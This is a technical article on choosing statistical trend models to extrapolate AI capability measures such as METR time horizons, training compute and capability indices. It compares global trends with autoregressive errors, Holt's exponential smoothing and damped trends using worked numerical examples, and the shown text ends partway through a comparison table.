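# Choosing trend models for long-range forecasts of AI capability growth

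## What goes into a long-range trend forecast of AI

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. To forecast artificial intelligence (AI) this way, a forecaster has to decide what to measure and how to extend the measurements. The choice of how to extend them can change the forecast by years, even when nobody disputes the data. For example, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated when AI systems will be able to complete software tasks that take a person a month. The trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a central date of mid-2029, while the trend from 2024 and 2025 alone put half of the probability in late 2026 and 2027.

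### The four series

Long-range forecasts of AI mostly extend one of four kinds of series: benchmark scores, time horizons, training compute or algorithmic efficiency.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Because the percentage cannot pass 100, a single benchmark yields only a short series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. A longer series needs many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and its listed scores for notable models start with OpenAI's GPT-4 of March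 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, maintains an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single score per model from 41 benchmarks. The ECI's unit is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 (medium) at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The time horizon is a measure devised at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It expresses what a model can do as a length of human work. Skilled professionals attempt a set of software tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of each task. An AI then attempts the same tasks several times over, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures:

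P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs to complete the task, β sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, measured in minutes or hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can run unattended.

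The time-horizon series starts with GPT-2 in 2019 and has few points. Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend to 12 models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, it re-estimated 14 models, 11 of which belonged to the frontier series, the models that were the best on the measure when released. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses data on 26 AIs, the latest from May 2026. By then, few tasks in the suite were still hard for the best models, and METR marks values above 16 hours as unreliable. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

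Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is an input to AI development, so a further step is needed to get from a compute forecast to a forecast of what models can do. Data on training compute go back further than data on time horizons. Kwa and colleagues review earlier work that includes an analysis by Amodei and Hernandez of the years 2012 to 2018, and one by Sevilla and colleagues, who found that growth sped up around 2010 and so had data from before that year. The number of data points depends on the dataset's criteria for notable models.

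Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a given level of performance requires. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with a third of last year's compute, efficiency has tripled. Nobody can read this off a model directly, and researchers have to infer it from the other series. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

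C = k · log F + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, Meta's open models, with four models in each family that share a training recipe. Whatever compute could not explain in the progress of frontier models then counted as a rise in b. The result is a rate with no natural unit except "times less compute per year", and it rests on 12 models for its most sensitive number. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, within a range from no gain at all to fiftyfold.

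### Logarithms, drift and doubling time

Time horizons, training compute and algorithmic efficiency grow exponentially. GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds. Six years later, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. On a linear scale, the early models would all sit near the bottom of the chart, and the last few points would almost entirely determine a line fitted to the data. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios span equal distances, so a quantity that grows by the same percentage every year forms a straight line.

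The measurement errors are another reason to use logarithms. In the table that METR published in January 2026, the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for the first GPT-4 and from 170 to 729 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The second interval is about a hundred times as wide in minutes, but the upper end of each is 4.3 times the lower end. They therefore have the same width on a log scale, which suits methods that assume a similar error at every point.

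Forecasters extend capability indices without taking logarithms, because the indices already behave like logarithms. Ho and colleagues found a close linear relation between their capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon, so a fixed increase in the score corresponds to a fixed multiple of task length. However, equal steps on a log scale are not necessarily equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AIs than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

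The slope of the line on the log scale is the drift, the average change per period in the logarithm of the series. Reports on AI seldom give the drift itself and prefer a doubling time or a yearly growth factor, which carry the same information:

yearly factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. That is 365/131 = 2.79 doublings a year, which gives a yearly growth factor of 2^2.79 = 6.9 and a drift of 2.79 × 0.693 = 1.93 a year in natural logarithms (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). Doubling times can make differences in yearly growth look smaller than they are. METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is 196.5 days, which is 1.5 times as long, but the yearly factor it implies is only 3.6, about half of 6.9.

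### The four choices in a forecast

The lead time of a forecast is how far ahead it reaches, from the last observation to the date in question. With logarithms to base 2, so that one unit is one doubling, the simplest trend forecast at a lead time of h years is

log₂ y = L + g · h

where L is the starting level and g the drift in doublings per year. To use it, a forecaster has to settle the starting level, the growth rate, the shape of the curve (here a straight line) and the width of the error band around it.

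A forecaster has to choose the starting level, because the latest observation can differ from the latest point on the fitted line. Kwa and colleagues found, for example, that o3 was above their long-run trend by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006). A forecaster who starts from the line assumes that the excess will fade, while one who starts from o3 carries it into every later year.

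The estimated growth rate depends on the estimation window, the stretch of past data the forecaster uses. An error in the growth rate has very different consequences from an error in the level. Suppose the true time horizon is 4 hours today and will double twice a year. Anna has the right growth rate but starts from 8 hours. Ben starts correctly from 4 hours but assumes 2.5 doublings a year.

| Lead time | True value | Anna's forecast (level wrong) | Ben's forecast (growth wrong) |
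|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 hours | 32 hours, 2 times too high | 23 hours, 1.4 times too high |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 128 hours, 2 times too high | 128 hours, 2 times too high |
| 5 years | 4,096 hours | 8,192 hours, 2 times too high | 23,170 hours, 5.7 times too high |

Anna's forecast is off by one doubling at every lead time. Ben's error grows by half a doubling each year, so his forecast is more accurate than Anna's for the first two years and less accurate after that. Anna's predicted date for any milestone is half a year too early, while Ben's predicted dates are further off for later milestones.

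Real estimates show the same imbalance. When METR changed its task suite, the largest revision to any one model cut its time horizon by 57%, or about 1.2 doublings. METR's doubling times in the same table were 196.5 days for the data since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. Over five years these come to 9, 14 and 21 doublings, or roughly 600-fold, 16,000-fold and 1.6 million-fold growth. (METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, so the exact values have since changed.) At a lead time of five years, the choice of window therefore matters far more than uncertainty about the current frontier. It helps that measurement errors mostly have little effect on the slope. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in the time horizon of any single model, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the estimates for all models together.

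The shape of the curve determines whether the growth rate g stays fixed. A straight line on the log scale means exponential growth throughout the forecast. The forecaster can instead let g fall or rise with lead time, or bend the curve towards a ceiling. These shapes can be nearly indistinguishable over the first year, but they diverge at long lead times.

Error bands look more objective than they are, because each covers only the sources of error that its maker included. Kwa and colleagues obtained an 80% interval about two years wide for the arrival of one-month AI by perturbing their tasks, runs, models and fitting choices. The interval excludes future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, projects the same measure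 with a band from 10,000 resamplings of the models, which leaves out uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. A narrow band of this kind shows that the past slope is well determined, but it doesn't cover whether the slope will last, which is usually the larger uncertainty.

### Testing a forecast before its date arrives

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2031. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, in a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human review. Forecasters usually run a hindcast instead. They make a forecast using only the data available at a past date, then compare it with what followed.

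Ho and colleagues ran a hindcast on their capability scale. They fitted a straight line to the frontier as of September 2024, and it came out slightly too low over the following year, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became the most capable. They chose that date because it was about the worst one for their method, so the small miss is somewhat reassuring, but this is a single hindcast with a lead time of one year.

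Hindcasts can also be easier than the forecasts they imitate. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, so a time-horizon hindcast from any earlier date uses values that nobody had at the time. Values can also be revised later, as when the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes in the January 2026 table. Kwa and colleagues found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, estimated without their shortest tasks, agrees with the trend since 2019. This supports the measurements but does not test a forecast, because it uses later data to predict earlier data.

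Hindcasts can be scored by percentage error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. This works well for small misses but badly for large ones. If the outcome is 4 hours, a forecast of 16 hours has an error of +300% and a forecast of 1 hour has an error of −75%, although each is wrong by a factor of four. Because forecasts of a positive quantity can't be more than 100% too low, ranking methods by average absolute percentage error favours those that forecast low. Error in log units, which is the logarithm of the forecast minus the logarithm of the outcome, treats the two misses alike, at plus and minus two doublings. It is the better measure for series that may grow a thousandfold over the lead time. For an index such as the ECI, error in index points serves the same purpose.

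Many published trends instead report a measure of fit, commonly R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. A high R² is weak evidence that a curve forecasts well. Almost any rising curve fits a rising series closely, and a curve with more adjustable parameters fits more closely still, partly because it fits noise. This problem is worse in small samples. Ho and colleagues related time horizons to scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, with an R² of 0.97, but discounted the result because it rested on around 10 AI models. Some other benchmarks had a negative R² on AI models held out of the fit, meaning that guessing the average would have predicted time horizons better. This test was still easier than a hindcast, because they chose the held-out models at random, so the fit could use data from models released later than the ones being predicted.

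All of this becomes harder when a forecast is long relative to its data, meaning that its lead time is a large fraction of the length of the series. Five years is less than a third of the length of a compute record that begins in 2010. It is about 70% of the length of the time-horizon series, which covers about seven years, and more than twice the length of the part of that series that starts in 2024. The longer the lead time relative to the series, the fewer hindcasts can test the forecast. A five-year hindcast of time horizons that we can check in 2026 has to start in 2021, when the frontier series consisted of only GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

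## One trend line with autoregressive errors

Most published trend lines for AI are global trends, meaning one line through the whole series with a growth rate that never changes. The lines that Kwa and colleagues drew through time horizons and Ho and colleagues drew through capability scores both have this form. With y(t) for the logarithm of the measurement at time t, the model is

y(t) = a + b·t + u(t)

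where a sets the height of the line, b is its slope (the drift) and u(t) is the deviation, the gap between the observation and the line. The usual fitting method, ordinary least squares, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared deviations as small as possible. If the last observation came at time n, the forecast for h periods later is the height of the line at that date, a + b·(n + h).

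Because the forecast starts from the line, it can begin well below the latest observation, as with o3. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 8 hours, while the line is at 4 hours and rises by two doublings a year. The forecast for tomorrow is then 4 hours, and the line won't reach 8 for six months. A frontier series can't fall, so the forecast is impossible until then. Returning to the line at once makes sense if the excess is measurement noise, which doesn't affect the next model, but less so if the excess comes from something later models will share, such as a better training method.

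### Adding errors that persist

Autoregressive errors are deviations that persist for a while and shrink by a fixed fraction each period:

u(t) = φ·u(t−1) + e(t)

Here φ is the share of a deviation that survives from one period to the next, and e(t) is a new surprise, which averages zero and is unrelated to earlier surprises. Applying the equation twice from the last observation gives

u(n+2) = φ·u(n+1) + e(n+2) = φ²·u(n) + φ·e(n+1) + e(n+2)

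After h steps, the first term is φ^h·u(n) and the rest consists of future surprises. Nobody can predict those, so their expected value is zero, and the forecast is

a + b·(n+h) + φ^h·u(n)

The first two terms are the height of the line at the target date. The third is what remains by then of today's deviation. If a series stands one doubling above its line and φ is 0.8 per quarter, the forecast after eight quarters is 0.8^8 = 0.17 doublings above the line. The remainder depends heavily on φ:

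| Lead time | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.95 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 quarters | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 8 quarters | less than 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 20 quarters | less than 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1 |

When a series is above its trend line, the model therefore forecasts slower growth than the trend until the excess has faded. With φ = 0.8 and a drift of two doublings a year, the series in the example grows by 1.4 doublings in the first year, because it loses 0.6 of its one-doubling lead.

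The extra term corrects the starting level without changing the slope. It would help with Anna's error in the earlier example, but not with Ben's. Inder and Snyder (1997), in *Trend stability and structural change*, found a similar pattern in business and economic series, where the term reduced errors at short lead times but lost its advantage at the longest.

The model also implies a particular error band. If each surprise has variance σ², the surprises between now and the target date add up to a forecast variance of

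σ² · (1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

For φ = 0.8 this is 2.70σ² after eight quarters and 2.78σ² after twenty, so the band hardly widens between the second year and the fifth. Such a narrow band is hard to believe for a five-year forecast of AI. It results from the formula's assumptions that a, b and φ are known and that the trend line never changes.

### Estimating the line and φ

The simplest procedure is to fit the line by ordinary least squares, then regress each deviation from it on the one before to estimate φ. *Forecasting autoregressive time series in the presence of deterministic components* (Ng and Vogelsang, 2002) showed that when deviations are very persistent, this gives much less precise forecasts than a single regression of y(t) on time and the previous value y(t−1).

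Generalized least squares uses φ to remove the persistence before fitting the line. Subtracting φ times the previous observation from each observation gives

y(t) − φ·y(t−1) = a·(1 − φ) + b·(t − φ·(t−1)) + e(t)

The only error left is e(t), which is uncorrelated from one period to the next, so least squares works well on the transformed data. Since φ is unknown, the forecaster must use an estimate, and usually alternates between estimating φ and estimating the line. The first observation has no earlier observation to subtract. The Cochrane–Orcutt version drops the first observation, while the Prais–Winsten version keeps it and multiplies it by √(1 − φ²).

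Canjels and Watson (1994), in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*, found that losing one observation matters a great deal when φ is close to 1. The factor 1 − φ is then close to zero, so the transformed data contain almost no information about a, which makes the estimate of b erratic. In their large-sample results for φ = 1, the Cochrane–Orcutt estimate missed the true slope by more than two standard deviations of the ideal estimator about 20% of the time. The Prais–Winsten estimate did so about 5% of the time, and they recommend that method for most applied work.

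Maximum likelihood estimates a, b, φ and σ together by searching for the values that make the observed data most probable. Like the other methods, it tends to underestimate φ in short series, because the forecaster can't observe the true deviations, only the gaps between the data and a line fitted to the same data. If a short series stays above the true line throughout, the fitted line shifts up toward the data, and the gaps no longer show the long-lasting deviation.

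The problem is extreme with three equally spaced observations. Their deviations from a least-squares line are always a multiple of 1, −2, 1, so regressing each deviation on the one before gives φ = −0.8, whatever the true value is. More observations weaken the effect, but it is still noticeable in long economic series. Fredricsson, in *A New Method for Interval Forecasting of Autoregressive Time Series*, compared maximum likelihood with an estimator that corrects for the bias. For annual data on US wages starting in 1900, the correction raised the average estimate from 0.909 to 0.977. In the simple model above, that would lengthen the time a deviation takes to halve from about 7 years to about 30.

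The ordinary confidence interval for the slope is also too narrow when errors persist, because the standard formula assumes the errors are independent. Canjels and Watson built intervals that allow for uncertainty about φ and applied them to growth in GDP per person in 128 countries. Most of the intervals were wide, even though every country had at least 20 annual observations, which is more than many AI series have.

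### When φ is close to 1

At φ = 1, a deviation from the line never fades. The forecast becomes a + b·(n+h) + u(n), which equals y(n) + b·h, the latest observation plus h periods of drift. This is the random walk with drift, which belongs with the local trends of the next section. The forecast variance becomes σ²·h, so the band keeps widening with the horizon h.

The best way to estimate the slope also depends on φ. If φ = 1, every surprise stays in the series permanently, and the best estimate of the drift is the average change per period, (y(n) − y(1))/(n − 1). This uses only the first and last observations, because the ones in between add no information about the drift. Canjels and Watson report that ordinary least squares still does fairly well in this case, with a variance 20% higher than that of the average change. Using the average change when φ is well below 1 is a bigger mistake.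 When φ is 0.5, it is a much worse estimate than the least-squares slope, because noise in the two end points affects it directly.

A unit-root test, which assumes φ = 1 and rejects it only on strong evidence, has little power with 10 to 20 observations, so it will seldom reject φ = 1 even when the true value is well below 1. The best-known version, the Dickey-Fuller test, divides the gap between the estimated φ and 1 by the estimate's standard error. For a true φ of 0.8 and 15 observations, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of √((1 − 0.8²)/15) = 0.15, so 0.8 and 1 are little more than one standard error apart. The estimate also has to be unusually low before the test rejects φ = 1, because the downward bias produces low estimates even when φ is 1. And if φ is 0.95 per quarter, a deviation takes more than three years to halve, so a four-year series covers little more than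 one halving.

The estimate of φ can also be high because growth sped up partway through the series. A single straight line then runs below the data at both ends and above them in the middle, so the deviations come in long runs of the same sign, which look like persistence. *Modelling Nonstationary Time Series using Trend-Stationary Hypothesis* (Abdikhadir, 2025) recounts that Perron made this kind of objection in 1989 to the finding that most economic series have φ = 1, arguing that many of them fluctuate around a trend that has shifted. Forecasters can rarely tell the two explanations apart from a short AI series, and they lead to very different forecasts.

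By comparison, the uncertainty about φ has a limited effect. For a given slope, moving φ from 0 to 1 changes the central forecast by at most today's deviation from the trend line.

### Which methods forecast best in simulations

In *Forecasting Using the Linear Trend Model with Autoregressive Errors*, Falk and Roy (2005) compared forecasting methods on series simulated from this model with known values of φ, including φ = 1. They tested ordinary least squares, generalized least squares, generalized least squares with a correction for the bias in φ, and methods that begin with a unit-root test. They concluded that the best method depends on the circumstances. They also made real-time forecasts of seven major macroeconomic series, and Prais–Winsten with a bias correction developed by Roy and Fuller was the best method for five of them. This favours correcting φ upwards, but seven macroeconomic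 series aren't enough to show that the correction is best for other kinds of data.

Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, mapped the circumstances for a simpler choice. They generated series with five values of φ and between 25 and 1,000 observations, and forecast up to 100 periods ahead, with 20,000 trials for each setting. One method estimated a line with autoregressive errors. A second assumed φ = 1, and a third chose between those two by a Dickey–Fuller test. The first two compared as follows on mean squared error:

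| True φ | More accurate method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Assuming φ = 1, in every case |
| 0.99 | Assuming φ = 1, except with more than about 600 observations |
| 0.97 | The estimated line in many cases, but assuming φ = 1 for short series and long lead times |
| 0.9 | Assuming φ = 1 for short and medium series, the estimated line for long ones |
| 0.5 | The estimated line, in every case |

Assuming φ = 1 can give better forecasts than estimating φ, even when the assumption is false. Bias in the estimate of φ makes the estimated line less accurate, and the estimate is sometimes above 1. The forecast deviation from the line then grows each period instead of shrinking, which makes long-range forecasts absurd. Diebold and Kilian replaced those forecasts with ones that assume φ = 1. This made the estimated line much more accurate in short series but did not change the overall pattern.

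Wrongly assuming φ = 1 also increases forecast error. In long series with φ below 1, it roughly doubles the mean squared error at long lead times, which makes the typical miss about 1.4 times as large. This happens because the forecast carries today's deviation forward in full, while the actual deviation at the target date is unrelated to it. In shorter series with φ = 0.5, the loss of accuracy grew steadily with lead time. Diebold and Kilian had no explanation for this, but a likely one is that the method takes its slope from the two end points, so noise in those points causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to the lead time.

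Pretesting almost always did at least as well as assuming φ = 1 throughout, and it beat the estimated line in much of the range. For annual data, Diebold and Kilian recommend pretesting for series of up to 70 observations. In the shortest series, though, the test rarely rejected φ = 1 unless the true value was far below 1, so pretesting was mostly the same as assuming φ = 1.

None of the simulated series was as short as 10 to 20 observations, but the problems that make the estimated line less accurate get worse as series get shorter. For a short AI series, the safer default is therefore to assume that φ is 1 or close to it, unless the deviations clearly fade within a few periods. The simulations did not include changes in growth, since every series had a constant drift.

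Fredricsson's method avoids the choice by widening the error band according to how close the estimated φ is to 1. In his simulations, the average coverage of 95% bands differed from 95% by as much as 11.8 percentage points with ordinary maximum likelihood. Correcting the bias in the estimate of φ reduced the largest error to 4.2 points, and adjusting the width as well reduced it to 2.2.

### Irregular release dates

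The formulas so far assume equal intervals between observations, but AI models are released at irregular intervals. If φ is the share of a deviation that remains after one quarter, the share that remains after Δ quarters is φ^Δ. With φ = 0.8, that is 93% after one month, 64% after six months and 41% after a year.

A forecaster who numbers the releases 1, 2, 3 and so on estimates a φ per release, which combines the different gaps between releases into one figure. If the estimate is 0.8 and releases come two months apart on average, there are 12 releases in eight quarters, and the share of a deviation that survives is 0.8^12 = 0.07. Treating 0.8 as a quarterly figure gives 0.8^8 = 0.17. The estimate also goes out of date if releases become more frequent, even if the deviations behave as before.

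Closely spaced releases also distort the fitted line. Two models released a month apart share most of their deviation from the trend, so the second adds little information about it. Ordinary least squares treats them as independent observations, which gives too much weight to periods with many releases. Generalized least squares can correct for this if it sets the correlation across a gap of length Δ to φ^Δ, instead of using a single φ for every gap.

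The trend model also needs a separate error term for measurement noise. The autoregressive term gives two AI models released on the same day identical deviations from the trend, since φ^0 = 1, but noise will make their measured scores differ. Without the noise term, such differences between neighbouring releases make the estimate of φ too low. With it, the forecaster treats part of the latest deviation as noise and carries only the rest forward.

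Some forecasters may prefer to replace irregular dates with equal intervals by recording the best score so far at the end of each quarter. The series then stays flat between records while the trend line keeps rising. If the line rises by two doublings a year, three quarters without a record lower the series' deviation from the line by 1.5 doublings, and the next record raises it in one jump. An estimate of φ from such data therefore partly reflects the timing of releases rather than how long a technical lead lasts.

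## Trends that update as data arrive

A global trend has a single slope, so a lasting change in growth appears only as a long run of deviations from the line. A local trend has a current level and growth rate, and the forecaster revises both after each observation. The best-known version is Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing. Charles Holt described it in a 1957 report to the US Office of Naval Research, *Forecasting seasonals and trends by exponentially weighted moving averages*, reprinted in a journal in 2004.

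### Holt's method step by step

Let L(t) be the level of the series at time t and g(t) its growth per period, both in logarithms. Before each observation, the forecast is the last level plus one period of growth. The one-step error is the gap between the observation and that forecast:

e(t) = y(t) − L(t−1) − g(t−1)

The forecaster adds a share α of this error to the level and a share γ to the growth rate:

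L(t) = L(t−1) + g(t−1) + α·e(t)

g(t) = g(t−1) + γ·e(t)

After the last observation, at time n, the forecast for h periods later is L(n) + h·g(n). This is a straight line that starts at the latest level and rises at the latest growth rate. The shares α and γ are the smoothing constants, and forecasters usually keep them between 0 and 1. (Some software defines the growth constant as a share of the revision to the level. In that case γ is the product of the software's two constants.)

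Take an invented series of time horizons in base-2 logarithms of hours. It starts at a level of 2, which is 4 hours, and grows by 0.5 a quarter, or two doublings a year. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, four quarters of data change the level and growth rate as follows:

| Quarter | Forecast | Observed | Error | New level | New growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.90 | +0.40 | 2.70 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 3.44 | +0.20 | 3.34 | 0.56 |
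| 3 | 3.90 | 3.60 | −0.30 | 3.75 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 4.28 | 4.88 | +0.60 | 4.58 | 0.59 |

The growth rate has risen from 0.50 to 0.59 doublings a quarter. Over the next five years, the increase adds 20 quarters × 0.09 = 1.8 doublings, so the forecast is 3.5 times as high as it would be from the same level with the old growth rate.

An error of e changes the forecast at lead time h by (α + γ·h)·e. The fourth quarter's surprise of 0.6 doublings raised the forecast for the next quarter by 0.36 and the forecast for five years ahead by 1.5. SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* gives the same expression for the effect of a past surprise on the series itself. Magnifying surprises is therefore appropriate if they change the growth rate, but if they are mostly measurement noise, Holt's method turns small measurement errors into large forecast errors.

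### Choosing the smoothing constants

The best value of α depends on how much of a typical surprise lasts. Scott (2017), in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, explains this with a simpler model without growth, in which an underlying level moves at random and each observation adds noise. If the level never moves, the best forecast is the simple average of all past data. If there is no noise, the best forecast is the latest observation. When the level moves and the observations are noisy, the best forecast gives older observations exponentially smaller weights, at a rate set by the ratio of the variance of the level's movements to the variance of the noise. The smoothing constants therefore act much like an estimation window, except that old data fade out gradually.

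Forecasters choose the two constants that minimize the sum of squared one-step errors over the past data. They also need a starting level and a starting growth rate. Inder and Snyder estimated all four numbers together, beginning with a grid search because the sum of squares can have more than one low point.

A forecaster of AI usually has one short series, in which the starting growth rate can still influence the last estimate. Gardner's (2006) review, *Exponential smoothing*, reports that starting values made little difference to average accuracy in a large comparison by Makridakis and Hibon, who warned that this might not hold for individual series.

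Holt's equations also assume equal intervals between observations. Gardner describes Wright's 1986 modification, which can handle irregular dates because it weights each observation by its age. This makes it a natural choice for AI releases.

### Special cases

Setting some of the constants to 0 or 1 turns Holt's method into simpler models, including two from the previous section:

| Level constant α | Growth constant γ | Resulting model |
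|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Global trend |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0 | Constant-growth local trend |
| 1 | 0 | Random walk with drift |
| Above 0 | Above 0 | Holt's method with a changing growth rate |

When both constants are zero, errors don't change the level or the growth rate, so the forecast extends the starting line. If the forecaster picks the starting values by least squares, that line is the ordinary least-squares trend.

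In a constant-growth local trend, surprises change the level but not the growth rate. Inder and Snyder began to study this model separately when they noticed that their estimate of the growth constant, which sets how much surprises change the growth rate, was often zero. Mostly because of these zero estimates, the model gave the same forecasts as the full method for 43% to 53% of their 51 business and economic series, depending on lead time. They concluded that structural change often affects the level of a series but not its growth rate.

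However, the starting values partly determine how often the growth constant is estimated as zero. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted a more general version of Holt's method to 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics. When they estimated the starting growth rate from the first five observations, the fit reduced to a random walk with drift in 2.5% of the series and to a global trend in 0.1%. When they estimated it from a line fitted to all the observations, those shares rose to 8.4% and 7.9%. A starting growth rate estimated from the whole series leaves less for the updates to correct. An estimate of γ = 0 is therefore weak evidence that growth was constant, particularly when the starting values use all the data.

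A random walk with drift moves the level all the way to each new observation. Its estimated drift depends only on the first and last observations, so the last one sets the forecast's starting level and also helps determine the drift.

The time horizon doubled 11.7 times in the six years from GPT-2 to o3, a drift of 1.95 doublings a year. If o3's measured value is one doubling too high, the drift is too high by one sixth of a doubling a year, and a five-year forecast is too high by 1 + 5/6, or about 1.8 doublings. The same mistake in GPT-2's value would make the forecast about 0.8 doublings too low. With α between 0 and 1, the best estimate of the drift gives weight to several observations near each end, so a single bad measurement causes a smaller error.

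Gardner considers it an open question when to fix the growth rate and when to revise it. His review also describes Theta, a constant-growth method that did well in a forecasting contest using a drift equal to half the slope of the least-squares line. He says nobody knows why half the slope should be better than any other fraction.

### Damping the growth rate

A damped trend is a local trend whose projected growth shrinks with each further period of lead time. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed the method because straight-line forecasts had tended to overshoot at long lead times. They multiplied the growth rate by a damping factor d in every period, both while updating the trend and while forecasting:

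L(t) = L(t−1) + d·g(t−1) + α·e(t)

g(t) = d·g(t−1) + γ·e(t)

Here e(t) is the observation minus L(t−1) + d·g(t−1), and the forecast for h periods ahead is

L(n) + (d + d² + … + d^h)·g(n)

With d = 1, this is Holt's method. With d below 1, the sum in the brackets approaches d/(1 − d), so the forecast levels off. If d is 0.9 per quarter, all future growth adds up to nine times the current quarter's growth. (Some software starts the damping one period later, which makes it ten times.)

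Gardner and McKenzie's trend was a straight line in the units of the series, so damping slowed linear growth. On a log scale, damping slows exponential growth and eventually stops it, so choosing d amounts to predicting how much progress remains. An AI measure that currently grows by 0.5 doublings a quarter would have 4.5 doublings left, or growth by a factor of 23, however far ahead the forecast goes. Expressed in hours, the forecast steepens for nearly three years and then flattens towards its ceiling.

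The forecast depends heavily on the period to which the factor applies. A factor of 0.9 per quarter is 0.66 per year, so the growth rate halves about every 20 months. Applying 0.9 per year to the same series would make the remaining growth nine times the yearly two doublings, or 18 doublings instead of 4.5.

Forecasters first justified damping as a practical precaution against noisy or erratic trends. McKenzie and Gardner (2009) later gave it a clearer basis in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*. In their model, the current growth rate continues into the next period with probability d; otherwise, a new, unrelated rate replaces it. The chance that today's rate, g, survives for h periods is d^h. If replacement rates average zero, expected growth h periods from now is d^h·g, which is the damped trend's projection. With d = 0.9 per quarter, a growth rate lasts nine quarters on average.

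This derivation also shows where damping goes wrong for AI. The forecast levels off because replacement growth rates average zero, with declines as likely as increases. A frontier series can't decline, and METR's estimates of the growth of time horizons, though they differ greatly by window, are all far above zero. If replacement rates average D instead, the expected growth h periods ahead is

D + d^h·(g − D)

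Growth then moves from its current rate towards D and continues there. Scott's software includes this version, under the name "semilocal linear trend", for long-range forecasts. The table compares the forecasts for a series that currently grows by 0.5 doublings a quarter, with d = 0.9 per quarter and a long-run rate of 0.25:

| Lead time | Constant growth | Damped towards zero | Damped towards 0.25 a quarter |
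|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 doublings | 1.5 doublings | 1.8 doublings |
| 2 years | 4.0 doublings | 2.6 doublings | 3.3 doublings |
| 5 years | 10.0 doublings | 4.0 doublings | 7.0 doublings |
| 10 years | 20.0 doublings | 4.4 doublings | 12.2 doublings |

The difference is just as large with real estimates. METR's January 2026 growth rates for the periods since 2024 and since 2019 imply 21 and 9 doublings over five years. Starting from the faster rate and damping towards the slower one with d = 0.9 per quarter gives about 14 doublings. Damping towards zero instead gives 8, fewer than the 9 from the undamped slower rate.

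A non-zero long-run rate also limits how far the growth rate can drift. In Holt's method, revisions to growth accumulate and growth is never pulled back towards a long-run rate, so error bands become very wide at long lead times. Scott forecast the S&P 500 share index for 360 days from five years of daily prices. The central forecasts were similar with and without a long-run rate, but without one the error band was so wide that it implied a small chance of the index falling close to zero.

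The weakness of this approach is that a short series contains little information about D. If each growth rate lasts nine quarters on average, seven years of data cover about three growth rates, and their average predicts the next one poorly. A forecaster must often choose D by judgement, and for lead times of five years or more this choice affects the forecast more than d does.

### Passing and lasting shocks

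The trend models differ most clearly in how much their forecasts change after an unexpected result. The next table shows how many doublings are added to each forecast, at various lead times, when the latest AI model is one doubling above its forecast. The slope of the global trend and the drift of the random walk are held fixed.

| Model | 1 quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
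| Global trend with autoregressive errors, φ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Constant-growth local trend, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
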